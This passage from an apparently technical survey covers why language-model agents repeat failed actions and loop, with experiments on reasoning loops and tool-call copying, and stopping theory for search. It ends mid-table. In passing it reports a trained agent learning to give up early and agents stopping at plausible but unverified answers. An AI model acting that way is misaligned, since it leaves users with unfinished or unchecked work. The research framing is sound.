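Other lists have no category for loops. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected over 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude models. They used seven categories, including planning errors, false assumptions and forgotten constraints. In one of their examples, a robot keeps dropping a block because its gripper fails at random, and the robot doesn't check the block's position again. They class this as an environment failure, although other researchers might have called it repetition.

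Wang and colleagues found that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This doesn't contradict the high rate of step repetition in MAST, because Wang and colleagues' categories could not have shown such a rate. They checked the labels on 40 runs, where the human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.61 and the model judge agreed with the human labels at 0.84.

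Their work also distinguishes a long task from a long run. They define a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need, such as eight for finding and buying headphones online. An agent that takes 50 steps to make such a purchase because it keeps failing at one part is still doing a short task. If researchers measured difficulty by the number of recorded steps, every loop would make the task look harder than it was.

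Automatic labelling also has limits. Rahman and colleagues tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in failed runs. The best found the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. In their own analysis, the model only classified mistakes that people had already marked. The model that labelled the MAST dataset had to find the failures itself, but it only had to mark whether each kind was present, which is easier than identifying the step.

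### From order to cause

Labels can show how often repetition occurs in a sample and what came before it, but not whether one caused the other. For example, the clustering of mistakes could arise even if no mistake affected the next step.

Wrong steps can cluster even when no step affects the next, because some runs are harder than others. In an invented example, the agent has a 2% chance of error at each step in 90% of runs and a 60% chance in the other 10%, which are much harder. All runs have the same length, and each step is independent of the one before. Most wrong steps then come from the hard runs, so the next step is wrong about 47% of the time after a wrong step and 4.5% of the time after a correct one. These rates are close to those in the study. Real steps do affect one another, so part of the observed clustering is probably causal, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to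 tell how much.

The same problem applies to the damage a loop does. Suppose an agent runs a command five times because it wrongly believes a program is installed. If the harness blocks the third attempt, the agent might use the remaining steps to install the program. Or it might keep its false belief and try a different command that fails for the same reason. The record of the original run contains only what happened without the block.

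Researchers have to change the system to find out whether a poor stopping rule causes failures, and some groups have done so. In ChatDev, one agent could end a conversation before the chief executive agent had agreed. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, and report that this contributed to a 9.4% increase in the overall success rate. The underlying model stayed the same, so this result is more direct evidence than label frequencies that a poor stopping rule can cause failures.

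Jha and colleagues replaced the ReAct agent with one in which ordinary software chooses which component to examine next, limits repeat visits to each component and ends the investigation. The language model only interprets the evidence for one component at a time. With GPT-5.1, the score for naming the right cause in at least two of three attempts rose from 8.6 to 86.1 out of 100.

This improvement can't be credited to the limits on repetition alone, because the new agent also searched more systematically and could revise its earlier conclusions. Its average input per run was also higher, at over 1.8 million tokens compared with 779,000 before. In many of the original ReAct failures, the agent had never retrieved the evidence it needed, so ending the repetition sooner would not have been enough to fix those runs.

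## Experiments on why language models repeat themselves

Labelled runs show that repeated actions often follow an earlier mistake, but they can't show why a model repeats a step that has already failed. To find out, researchers have trained small models on artificial tasks and edited the histories that agents read before their next action. Much of this work concerns repeated text, which was a problem before language model agents existed.

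Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetition in 2020 with *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Pipis and colleagues recount that models of that generation wrote generic, repetitive text at low temperatures and under beam search, although the ReAct paper later suggested beam search as a possible remedy for loops. In 2022, Xu and colleagues described a self-reinforcement effect, in which the more often a sentence has appeared in the text so far, the more likely the model is to write it again. Loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

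### Loops in written reasoning

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

The threshold is strict because a sound solution may reuse the same expression many times. If a ten-token sequence appearing ten times were enough, 49% of the greedy responses from one strong model, QwQ-32B, would count as looping, compared with 4% under the strict definition. When the researchers read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, nearly all were false alarms.

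All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and all looped less as the temperature rose. These are the rates at temperature 0 for two families of models:

| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

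Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. The OpenThinker3 models were trained by distillation, which means they learned as students from text written by a larger model, the teacher. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops.

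Harder problems generally produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easier problems. From a preliminary look at the responses, Pipis and colleagues suggest that this is because one of the main ways these models looped was by failing to stop after presenting an answer, a point they reached more often on easy problems. They then announced repeatedly that they would produce the answer in plain text.

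### When the correct step is hard to pick out

Pipis and colleagues propose that a model gets stuck when it can't identify the correct step but can always take an easy, circular one, such as restating a fact or starting again. They prove the core of this argument in Proposition 3.1.

Suppose that there are n equally common situations. In situation i, the training data contain the correct action aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an easy action a₀ with probability p. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities q₀, q₁, …, qₙ in all of them. Training looks for the values that minimise the average loss

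L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, the ratio of each action's frequency in the data to its learned probability is the same number μ:

p / q₀ = μ and (1 − p) / (n qᵢ) = μ

This gives q₀ = p / μ and qᵢ = (1 − p) / (nμ). Adding up all the probabilities gives 1 / μ, which must equal 1, so μ = 1. The learned probabilities are therefore

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) / n

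The hard actions together still have probability 1 − p, as in the training data. But greedy decoding compares single actions, and the hard ones have to share, like candidates who split a vote. With p = 0.3, the result depends on how many actions the model confuses:

| Confusable actions (n) | Probability of each | Probability of the easy action | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | The correct action |
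| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | One of the two candidates |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | The easy action |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | The easy action |

With two candidates for the correct action, the model moves on, although it has only an even chance of picking the right one. With three or more, it takes the easy action, even though the data favoured the correct action by 0.7 to 0.3. If the easy action leads back to the same situation, the model faces the same choice again and loops.

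This last step assumes that the probabilities are the same on every return. But a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes its whole history as input, so its probabilities could in principle differ the second time. Pipis and colleagues trained one to test whether they do.

### The star-graph experiment

The task uses a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a central root, and five spokes, each four steps long, run outward from the root. The goal is at the end of one spoke. The model receives the start, the goal and a list of all the connections, and must write a path from start to goal. The node labels change from one example to the next, so the model can't memorise a route.

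The training examples are walks that move one step closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn. Moving forward is also easy to learn from every node except the root, because the other nodes each have only one onward connection. At the root, the model has to work out which of the five spokes ends at the goal. If it can't, the proposition predicts a probability of 0.14 for each spoke and 0.3 for jumping back.

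A transformer with about 85 million parameters behaved much as predicted. Under greedy decoding, it often went from the start to the root and back, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a spoke at random. When the spokes were only two steps long, the model learned to choose correctly at the root, and the loops nearly disappeared. Only the length of the spokes changed, so this is good evidence that the difficulty of the choice caused the loops.

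### Why a higher temperature is only a stopgap

The formula for temperature shows what sampling can do for a model in this position. With five confusable spokes at 0.14 each and a jump back at 0.3, the probabilities at the root would be:

| Temperature | Jump back to the start | Take the correct spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% |

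Raising the temperature soon breaks the loop, but the model still hasn't learned which spoke is correct. Even an extremely high temperature would only make all six options equally likely, so the model would choose the correct spoke one time in six. A model that had learned the task would choose it 70% of the time.

The trained transformer had the same limitation. At higher temperatures it looped far less, but its accuracy rose only to about chance. In a variant, the training walks sometimes went down a wrong spoke and then returned, so the model could learn to explore. At temperature 1, this version reached the goal in 72% of cases, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The real students, the OpenThinker3 models, also rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

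Loops can also arise when no choice is hard. In another version of the task, the training walks picked a spoke at random, followed it to the end and, if the goal wasn't there, returned to the start and picked again. A perfect learner would give each spoke a probability of 0.2. The transformer came close, with errors of about 0.05, but its top choice was the same on consecutive visits to the start 80% of the time.

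Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. The model visited its preferred spoke almost 12 times per walk on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases. Raising the temperature solved the problem here, increasing accuracy to about 99% and making the walks as short as a perfect learner's. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited spokes also worked. Under greedy decoding, the model then never returned to the same spoke and always found the goal.

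The model's preference for a spoke was at least partly independent of what it had done before. Its second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and the model had not just seen itself make that choice, because greedy decoding never takes the second choice.

### The same patterns in a real model

In one AIME problem, twelve letters form six two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order. OpenThinker3-1.5B began well but then kept explaining this rule. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a key insight.

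This fits the idea that the student gave too little probability to the steps that would have made progress. It doesn't establish the exact mechanism, because nobody can list every step open to the model and measure its probability, as one can on a graph.

The result was different on a second problem, where the student had found the three valid sets of digits it needed but kept checking the same few sums. When the teacher continued from this point under greedy decoding, it got stuck in the same loop every time. When it continued from an earlier point in the same response, before most of the repetition, it corrected the student's mistake and solved the problem. The repetitive text may have helped keep the teacher in the loop when it would otherwise have made progress, although the two points also required different next steps.

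### How repetition strengthens itself

As a loop continues, the model assigns a higher probability to continuing it. In both of these responses, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect on the star graph by making one training example in a thousand an endless walk between the start and the root. This hardly changed the model's behaviour at the beginning of a walk, but once the model had gone back and forth several times, the probability of another jump back climbed towards 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of jumps from the root to the start rose from 6 to 34. Real training data also contain some passages that repeat the same text many times, and language models may learn to continue repetitions from these.

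In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process inside larger models. They wrote 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits or analysing a logical paradox. They distinguished numerical loops, in which a model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences.

They found that a statement loop starts before any sentence repeats word for word. They grouped sentences by the model's internal activity, which reflects their meaning, and saw the model return to the same groups in a regular cycle while the wording still varied. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent then, as the model kept making new attempts at a problem it couldn't solve. A monitor based on the internal activity detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, depending on the model,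 but it also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Their models gave most weight to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all repetitions, the model bases its prediction largely on them and produces another. This explanation of self-reinforcement is plausible, but they measured attention without altering it, so greater attention to repeated text could be a result of the loop as well as a cause.

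They also report no significant correlation between loops and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their own figures largely explain the difference:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
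| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In both families, larger models produce fewer statement loops, as on the AIME problems. Numerical loops are the only exception. Duan and colleagues also doubt that distillation matters, since one distilled 8B model looped less than most of the others. But Pipis and colleagues compared students with their own teachers, and one student that loops relatively little doesn't refute that comparison.

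### Agents that copy their own history

Evidence from written reasoning isn't enough to establish how agents behave because an agent, unlike a model that is only writing, receives an observation after every action, which may give it a reason to choose differently. In many loops, though, the observation contains nothing useful, as with the household game's repeated reply of "Nothing happens". Several groups have therefore tested agents directly.

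Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a game in which the agent repeatedly presses one of ten buttons, each with a different average reward. They wrote the agent's history themselves, starting with random choices and ending with the same button pressed up to 100 times. Gemma2 2B then chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, whatever its reward, while Gemma2 27B did so 14% of the time. Because the researchers controlled the history, this shows that repetition caused the small model to repeat the action, and that the effect was mostly absent in the larger one.

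The larger model repeated itself in another way, by soon settling on the best button it had found and no longer trying others. When it played 50 rounds itself, it tried on average only 65% of the buttons when there were ten and 45% when there were 20. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) describes the same behavior in a similar game, where agents' choices quickly became less varied before the agents had enough evidence. An agent can thus repeat an action because it has worked fairly well, and using a larger model doesn't necessarily prevent this.

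### The effect of recording a failed action

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether a model is less likely to repeat a failed action when the history includes that action and its error message. The experiment used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan introduced typical mistakes, such as a missing argument, into correct tool calls, then compared the probability of each faulty call before and after its failure was added to the history.

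The record of the failed call made every model more likely to write that call, by a factor of about 2.8 per token. Among four candidate calls, the faulty one's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54% on average. Greedy decoding produced the exact call 19% of the time after the failure and never before it.

To separate the effect of copying from that of failing to understand the error, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. 83% of the increase remained, so most of it came from having the call in the text. Longer error messages and an instruction not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference to the probability. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the increase.

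Further failures of the same call further raised the probability that the model would repeat it, which is the self-reinforcement effect in an agent's history. However, the second failure added much less than the first, and the third added even less. The effect was also weaker in the larger models of each family, and the experiment can't show whether it disappears above 1.7 billion parameters.

In Qwen3-8B, an agent several times larger, the record has the opposite effect: seeing its last call makes the agent less likely to repeat it. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 points from the agent's runs on coding problems and deleted the most recent tool call and its result from the history. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record in place and 48.8% of the time without it. At another 150 points, where the agent had looped, the record's exact wording hardly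 mattered. The agent repeated the call in 15% of samples with the original record, 18% with a one-line summary and 43% with no record.

The two results are compatible because the experiments started from different actions. Gumaan supplied mistakes that the models were unlikely to make by themselves, so the models repeated them mainly by copying. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had chosen, and without a record of them it was likely to choose them again. Gumaan also found that removing the record increased repetition when he let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions. With the normal history, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the harness deleted each failed attempt, the share rose to 80%, because under greedy decoding the model produces the same action whenever it is given the same text.

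An agent can therefore use a record to see what it has already tried, but it can also copy from it. Copying is strong in the smallest models, while in Qwen3-8B the information clearly matters more, though not enough to prevent loops. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a repeated call that returns the same observation. Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs with its full history available, and in 57% when the harness summarised older steps to save space.

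### What carries over from text to actions

The loop rates from written reasoning don't apply to agents. A response counted as a loop only if it contained the same 30 tokens 20 times, but an agent limited to seven steps can waste its whole run on three or four repeats. Temperature may also matter less for agents, since a new observation changes the input even under greedy decoding.

The reasoning behind Proposition 3.1 is more likely to apply to agents. Sending a similar query again is easy and nearly always possible, while the right query may be one of many that look equally promising. A useful observation narrows the candidates and makes the correct action easier to pick out, but an empty result does not. If this reasoning holds, agents should loop mainly when they learn nothing new from their observations. This is an inference from the proposition, which Pipis and colleagues tested only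 on graphs and compared with written solutions.

Experiments by Gumaan and by Schmied and colleagues show that self-reinforcement carries over to small agents. The evidence is weaker for larger agents, because Gemma2 27B mostly did not copy and Qwen3-8B usually used its record well.

### False observations and fewer loops

If unchanging observations sustain loops, false observations might break them. Zenkri and Brock (2026) came across this possibility in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, where a robot had to open a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, or joints, some of which block others. OpenAI's o1 chose which joint to move. It solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials both with camera images and with an exact description of the joints. With images, it misread the result of its actions far more often than with the description (22% against 5%), but it reached that success rate after 11 steps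 instead of 15.

With ten trials per condition, the difference in speed could be due to chance. To test whether misreadings can help an agent, Zenkri and Brock ran 210 trials in a simulation, with GPT-4o choosing the joints. They reversed the reported result of each action with a fixed probability between 0% and 60%. With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 23% of trials. With 40% of the reports false, success peaked at about two thirds of trials, 2.85 times the rate with accurate reports. The agent is unlikely to have reasoned better from these reports, since being right 60% of the time is little better than a coin toss.

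An action loop was any sequence of three or more actions that appeared at least twice in a trial. The share of trials with a loop fell over the same range, from about 80% with accurate reports to a low about 26% below that at 40% noise. Both measures got worse again with more noise.

Zenkri and Brock set the noise level themselves, so the changes in success and in loops are effects of the noise. More loops went with less success, but this is only a correlation (r = −0.69, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Noise may have improved success in some way other than by reducing loops, for example by making the agent try joints it had wrongly ruled out.

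The definition of a loop also creates some correlation between loops and failure. A trial ends when the agent succeeds, so failed trials are longer and give the agent more chances to repeat itself. An agent that picked among the four joints at random would repeat some three-action sequence in roughly three quarters of 20-step trials, but in less than a fifth of 10-step trials.

Chen and colleagues report a similar correlation in newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 85% and 68%. Runs with loops were longer here too, and harder tasks could cause both loops and failure.

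Chen and colleagues also reduced the loops directly, by training models to prefer the action that had ended a loop over the one that had repeated. In Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with a loop fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. In Qwen3-8B, loops fell further, from 57.3% to 6.1%, but success stayed at about 25%. The smaller model had partly learned to give up sooner, and it used about a third as many steps as before. At points where it had previously looped, it submitted an answer 24% of the time instead of 4%, but it was no more likely to take the step that had originally ended the loop.

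## When an agent should stop, in theory

Training Qwen3-8B to loop less made its runs much shorter but no more successful, so shorter runs aren't necessarily better. To judge whether an agent stopped too early or too late, we need a standard for when it should have stopped. Economists and statisticians developed two such standards in the mid-twentieth century, for people choosing among offers or deciding how much data to collect.

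### Satisficing

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1955 paper by Herbert Simon, describes a person selling a house. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each one before the next arrives. A seller who considers $15,000 acceptable can take the first offer above it, without working out whether a later buyer might pay $25,000. Simon called this minimum the aspiration level. Soon afterwards he introduced the word "satisficing", which became the name for taking the first option that meets a set standard.

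Simon argued for accepting a good enough option because finding the best one takes too much knowledge and calculation. He estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking only for a clearly winning position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. But this works only if the player can recognise a winning position. Similarly, an agent asked for the elevation of the High Plains could stop at the first passage that gives an elevation, if the agent can tell that the passage is about the right region.

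Satisficing is less clear about when to give up. If nothing meets the standard, Simon expected people to lower it or look for new kinds of options. For an agent, that would mean answering on weaker evidence or trying another source. An agent that never lowered its standard would query a broken search tool forever, but Simon called the falling standard a "vague principle" and gave no formula for how fast it should fall.

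### Weighing the next step against its cost

Sequential decision theory covers giving up as well as succeeding. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studies a person who can, at each stage, either stop and act or collect more information. Both collecting information and acting wrongly cause losses. The person should continue as long as the expected gain from continuing exceeds the loss from collecting more information.

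*The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) applies the same comparison to shopping. In its simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50. The expected best price falls to $2.25 with two sellers, $2.125 with three and about $2.06 with four. If each visit cost 10 cents, the second and third would save more than they cost, but the fourth would save only about 6 cents.

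That buyer chooses the number of visits in advance, but would spend less on average by deciding after each visit and stopping at the first $2 price. Including the cost of visits, the average total is $2.425 under the three-visit plan and $2.20 under this rule. A fixed step limit has the same weakness as the three-visit plan, because it does not depend on what the agent has found so far.

### Two routes to a threshold

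The two approaches can produce the same behaviour. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, describe a classic result by the economist Martin Weitzman. Suppose that each option costs c to inspect and that its value v comes from a known distribution. The best rule is to take the first option worth at least τ, where τ satisfies

E[max(0, v − τ)] = c

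At this threshold, the expected improvement from inspecting one more option equals the cost of inspecting it. Someone following this rule behaves the same as a satisficer with the standard τ.

The difference is where the standard comes from. In an appendix, Simon derived the best acceptance price for the house, which equals the amount the seller can expect by refusing today's offer and setting the best prices from then on. But he pointed out that calculating it would require almost complete information about future offers. A seller without that information can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. Simon's main argument was that people generally don't know the costs of searching, so there is no "optimal degree of persistence" for them to calculate. Stigler partly conceded this, writing that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how much search is rational.

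### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a search tool that may have failed without giving an error message. The chance that the source is dead is 0.2 at the outset. A live source returns a useless result half the time, and a dead one always does. After k useless results in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(dead) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵏ)

Suppose also that the agent would answer correctly 20% of the time from memory and 80% of the time after one useful result, so a useful result raises its chance of success by 0.6. Once it has a useful result, it answers. Each search subtracts 0.05 from its score and a correct answer adds 1, so 20 searches are worthwhile only if they produce more than one extra correct answer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same penalty in some of its experiments on failing search tools.

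The expected gain from another search is the chance that the source is alive, times 0.5, times 0.6:

| Useless results so far | P(dead) | Chance that the next result is useful | Expected gain from another search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.033 |

After four useless results, another search is worth 0.06, slightly more than it costs. After five, it is worth 0.033, so the agent should stop and answer from memory, even though there is still an 11% chance that the source works.

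The first useless result is weak evidence that a source is dead, because two thirds of sources whose first result is useless are still alive. Only an unbroken streak of useless results justifies leaving. If the task needed several facts, one useful result would prove that the source was alive, and the agent would restart its count. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that when sources can recover, an agent should base its decision on the current streak of useless results rather than the total.

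### Why looking one step ahead is enough here

The table compares stopping with making one more search. An agent could also plan several more, but in this example longer plans don't help. If the sixth result is useful, the agent answers. If it is useless, the chance that the source is dead rises to 0.94, and the seventh search is worth only 0.018. Every later search costs the same and is worth less, so searching further can't make up for the loss on the sixth.

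*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of a textbook on optimal stopping, contains the general proof. A problem is monotone if, once a further step isn't worth its cost, no later step will be either, whatever the agent observes. The proof works backwards from a deadline. One step before the deadline, the agent can only stop or take one more step, so it only needs to look one step ahead. If another step isn't worth its cost one step earlier, the agent should stop there too, because in a monotone problem it would take only that one step and then stop. The same reasoning applies to every earlier point. The result also holds without a deadline if the possible reward is bounded and the costs only accumulate, as they do here.

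Many tasks are not monotone. In the chapter's smallest counterexample, stopping immediately gives a reward of 1, stopping after one step gives 0 and stopping after two gives 2. An agent that looks only one step ahead stops immediately and misses the reward of 2. The question about the Colorado orogeny has this structure, because learning that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains doesn't give the elevation. If two searches together raised the chance of success by 0.6 and the first alone added nothing, such an agent would count the first search as a loss of 0.05, although the pair would be worth 0.5 after subtracting 0.05 for each search.

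If its probabilities are correct, an agent that looks only one step ahead may stop too soon but never too late. It continues only when taking one more step and then stopping is better than stopping now, and in that case continuing is right. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a program to decide how many tools an agent should receive, and they compare stopping with the best of all longer plans to avoid stopping too soon.

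### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Each row of this table changes one assumption in the example:

| Change | When the agent should stop |
|---|---|
| None | After 5 useless results |
| A search costs 0.01 instead of 0.05 | After 7 |
| The source is as likely to be dead as alive at the start | After 3 |
| A wrong answer costs 1, and the agent must answer | After 6 |
| A wrong answer costs 1, but the agent may decline to answer | After 5, without answering |
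| A dead source has a 5% chance of recovering before each new search | After 6 |
| A dead source has a 10% chance of recovering before each new search | Only after a useful result |
| Half of the reworded queries are equivalent to earlier ones | After 6 |
| The agent repeats exactly the same query | After 1 |

If each search used a fifth of the resources, an agent should make only two more searches before stopping, because each useless result halves the odds that the source can yield anything useful. The agent should therefore persist somewhat longer when searches use fewer resources, but not indefinitely.

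A penalty for wrong answers has little effect on how long an agent should search, and none if the agent may decline to answer. When a wrong answer is worth −1, answering from memory is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and answering after a useful result is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The gain from a useful result doubles to 1.2, which justifies one more search. If the agent may decline to answer, which is worth 0, the gain is again 0.6 and it should stop after five searches. If it has found nothing useful by then, it should decline instead of answering from memory.

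The chance that a source recovers makes the largest difference to when an agent should stop. With a 10% chance of recovery before each search, the probability that the source is alive never falls below 20%, so another search is always worth at least 0.06. An agent that checks an unfinished build is in a similar position. With a 5% chance of recovery, another search eventually stops being worthwhile. An agent would need to know which rate applies, but it can't tell from a few useless results. A fixed rule can't adapt to the recovery rate, and Zhang and colleagues found that stopping after five useless results can make an agent give up just before a late recovery.

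The example also assumes that each query is a fresh attempt. If a live source always returns the same text for the same query, an exact repeat cannot help, and rewording helps only if the new query can return something different. When half of the rewordings are effectively duplicates, each search is less likely to succeed, but each failure is also weaker evidence that the source is dead. In this example, the two effects nearly cancel out.

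### What a stopping rule needs

Any rule of this kind needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed if it answers now, an estimate of what it would gain by continuing, and a way to choose the next action from both estimates.

Models can be poor at estimating their own chance of success. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, let Qwen3-8B either answer a factual question immediately or first retrieve a text, which carried a penalty. The model answered 22.6% of questions correctly without retrieval and 57.8% when it always retrieved. The best choice for each question depends on whether the model can answer correctly without retrieval, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correction fitted to questions with known answers reduced this error to 0.029.

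To decide whether to continue, an agent needs to know how much another step would help, even if it has a perfect estimate of its current chance of success. Suppose two agents each have a 60% chance of already having everything they need, and another search carries a penalty of 0.05. If the search has a 30% chance of supplying the missing piece for one agent and a 2% chance for the other, only the first agent should continue. Feng and colleagues prove this point for choosing tools. It is also a reason to distrust rules such as "answer when 80% confident". *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studies when an agent should ask its user a question, criticises fixed confidence thresholds because they need separate tuning for each task.

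The gain from continuing is hard to measure because, as *ToolGate* (2026) points out, one can observe what happened after a tool call or after skipping it, but not both. More sampling would improve the estimate, but *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) notes that this uses the samples the agent is trying to save. Kalayci and colleagues partly avoid this problem by learning the threshold τ during the search. Their program keeps an optimistic estimate of τ and stops once its best result exceeds that estimate. It matched the quality of drawing a fixed number of samples while using 15–35% fewer.

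An agent can have the estimates it needs and still fail to act on them. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a game with three boxes, one containing a prize. The model could check a box, which reduced the final reward, or commit to one. When the prompt gave the probability for each box and the model could reason in writing, its play matched the researchers' derived policy in 94% of games. With the same probabilities but no written reasoning, it matched in only 20%. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on what it knows, since most of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested recognised useless results but rarely stopped because of them.

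### When nobody can check the answer

A house seller can see each offer and a shopper can see each price, but an agent sees only text and doesn't learn whether its answer is correct. A satisficing agent will therefore stop at a plausible answer, whether or not it is correct. The ReAct agent that compared a Venetian district with a film had met its own standard for stopping, but it had found neither of the board games it was looking for.

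The theory can handle some hidden outcomes. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* includes a proofreader who never learns how many misprints remain. Another reading is worthwhile if missing the misprints it is expected to catch would cost more than the reading. Suppose the text has ten misprints on average, each reading catches half of those that remain, and a reading costs as much as one missed misprint. Successive readings are then expected to catch 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 misprints, so the proofreader should stop after three.

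This works only because the proofreader knows how many misprints such texts usually contain and what share of them she catches in one reading. For an agent, the equivalent knowledge comes from past tasks with known answers. Feng and colleagues can calculate the true value of continuing only on such tasks, and Ding and colleagues needed them to correct the model's confidence. Kalayci and colleagues instead use scores from a reward model, which is trained to rate answers, so their program stops when the score is high enough, even if the answer is wrong.

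If a new task differs from past ones, the estimates can be wrong without any sign of it during the run. Further searching may even make them worse. If three web pages copied the same false claim, an agent that treats them as independent evidence will become more confident but no more accurate.

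## Measurements of searching too much and stopping too soon

In theory, an agent should stop when another search would gain too little to justify the resources it would use. To test whether agents do this, researchers must find out what an agent could already have answered at each point in a run. They have cut runs short and asked for an answer, labelled the evidence in each search result, and posed questions that no search can answer.

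### A definition of over-searching

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search after a model has obtained the correct outcome. The correct outcome is the answer if the question has one, and abstention if it doesn't. Abstention means declining to answer, expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification.

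This definition is hard to apply to a single run, because the model may be right by luck or switch between right and wrong answers as it reads new text. Xie and colleagues therefore measure over-searching across whole sets of questions. A model over-searches when further searches use more resources but no longer raise the share of correct outcomes.

They did estimate the excess for single questions as a check. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, removed its searches one by one from the end, and had it answer using only the rest. Six models made an average of 0.62 searches per question, when 0.364 would have been enough. The excess is about 70%, but only about one needless search in every four questions. The estimate also relies on hindsight. A model can guess correctly without searching, but the guess could have been wrong, so a search to confirm it may be reasonable.

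### Tokens Per Correctness

Their main measure is Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), the average cost of a correct outcome:

TPC = Σ Cost(q) / Σ Correct(q), with Cost(q) = g + 0.25x + 500s

For each question q, g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches. Correct(q) is 1 for a correct outcome and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, an agent handles the same ten questions in three ways:

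| Searches per question | Tokens generated | Tokens read | Cost per question | Correct outcomes | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 150 | 5 | 300 |
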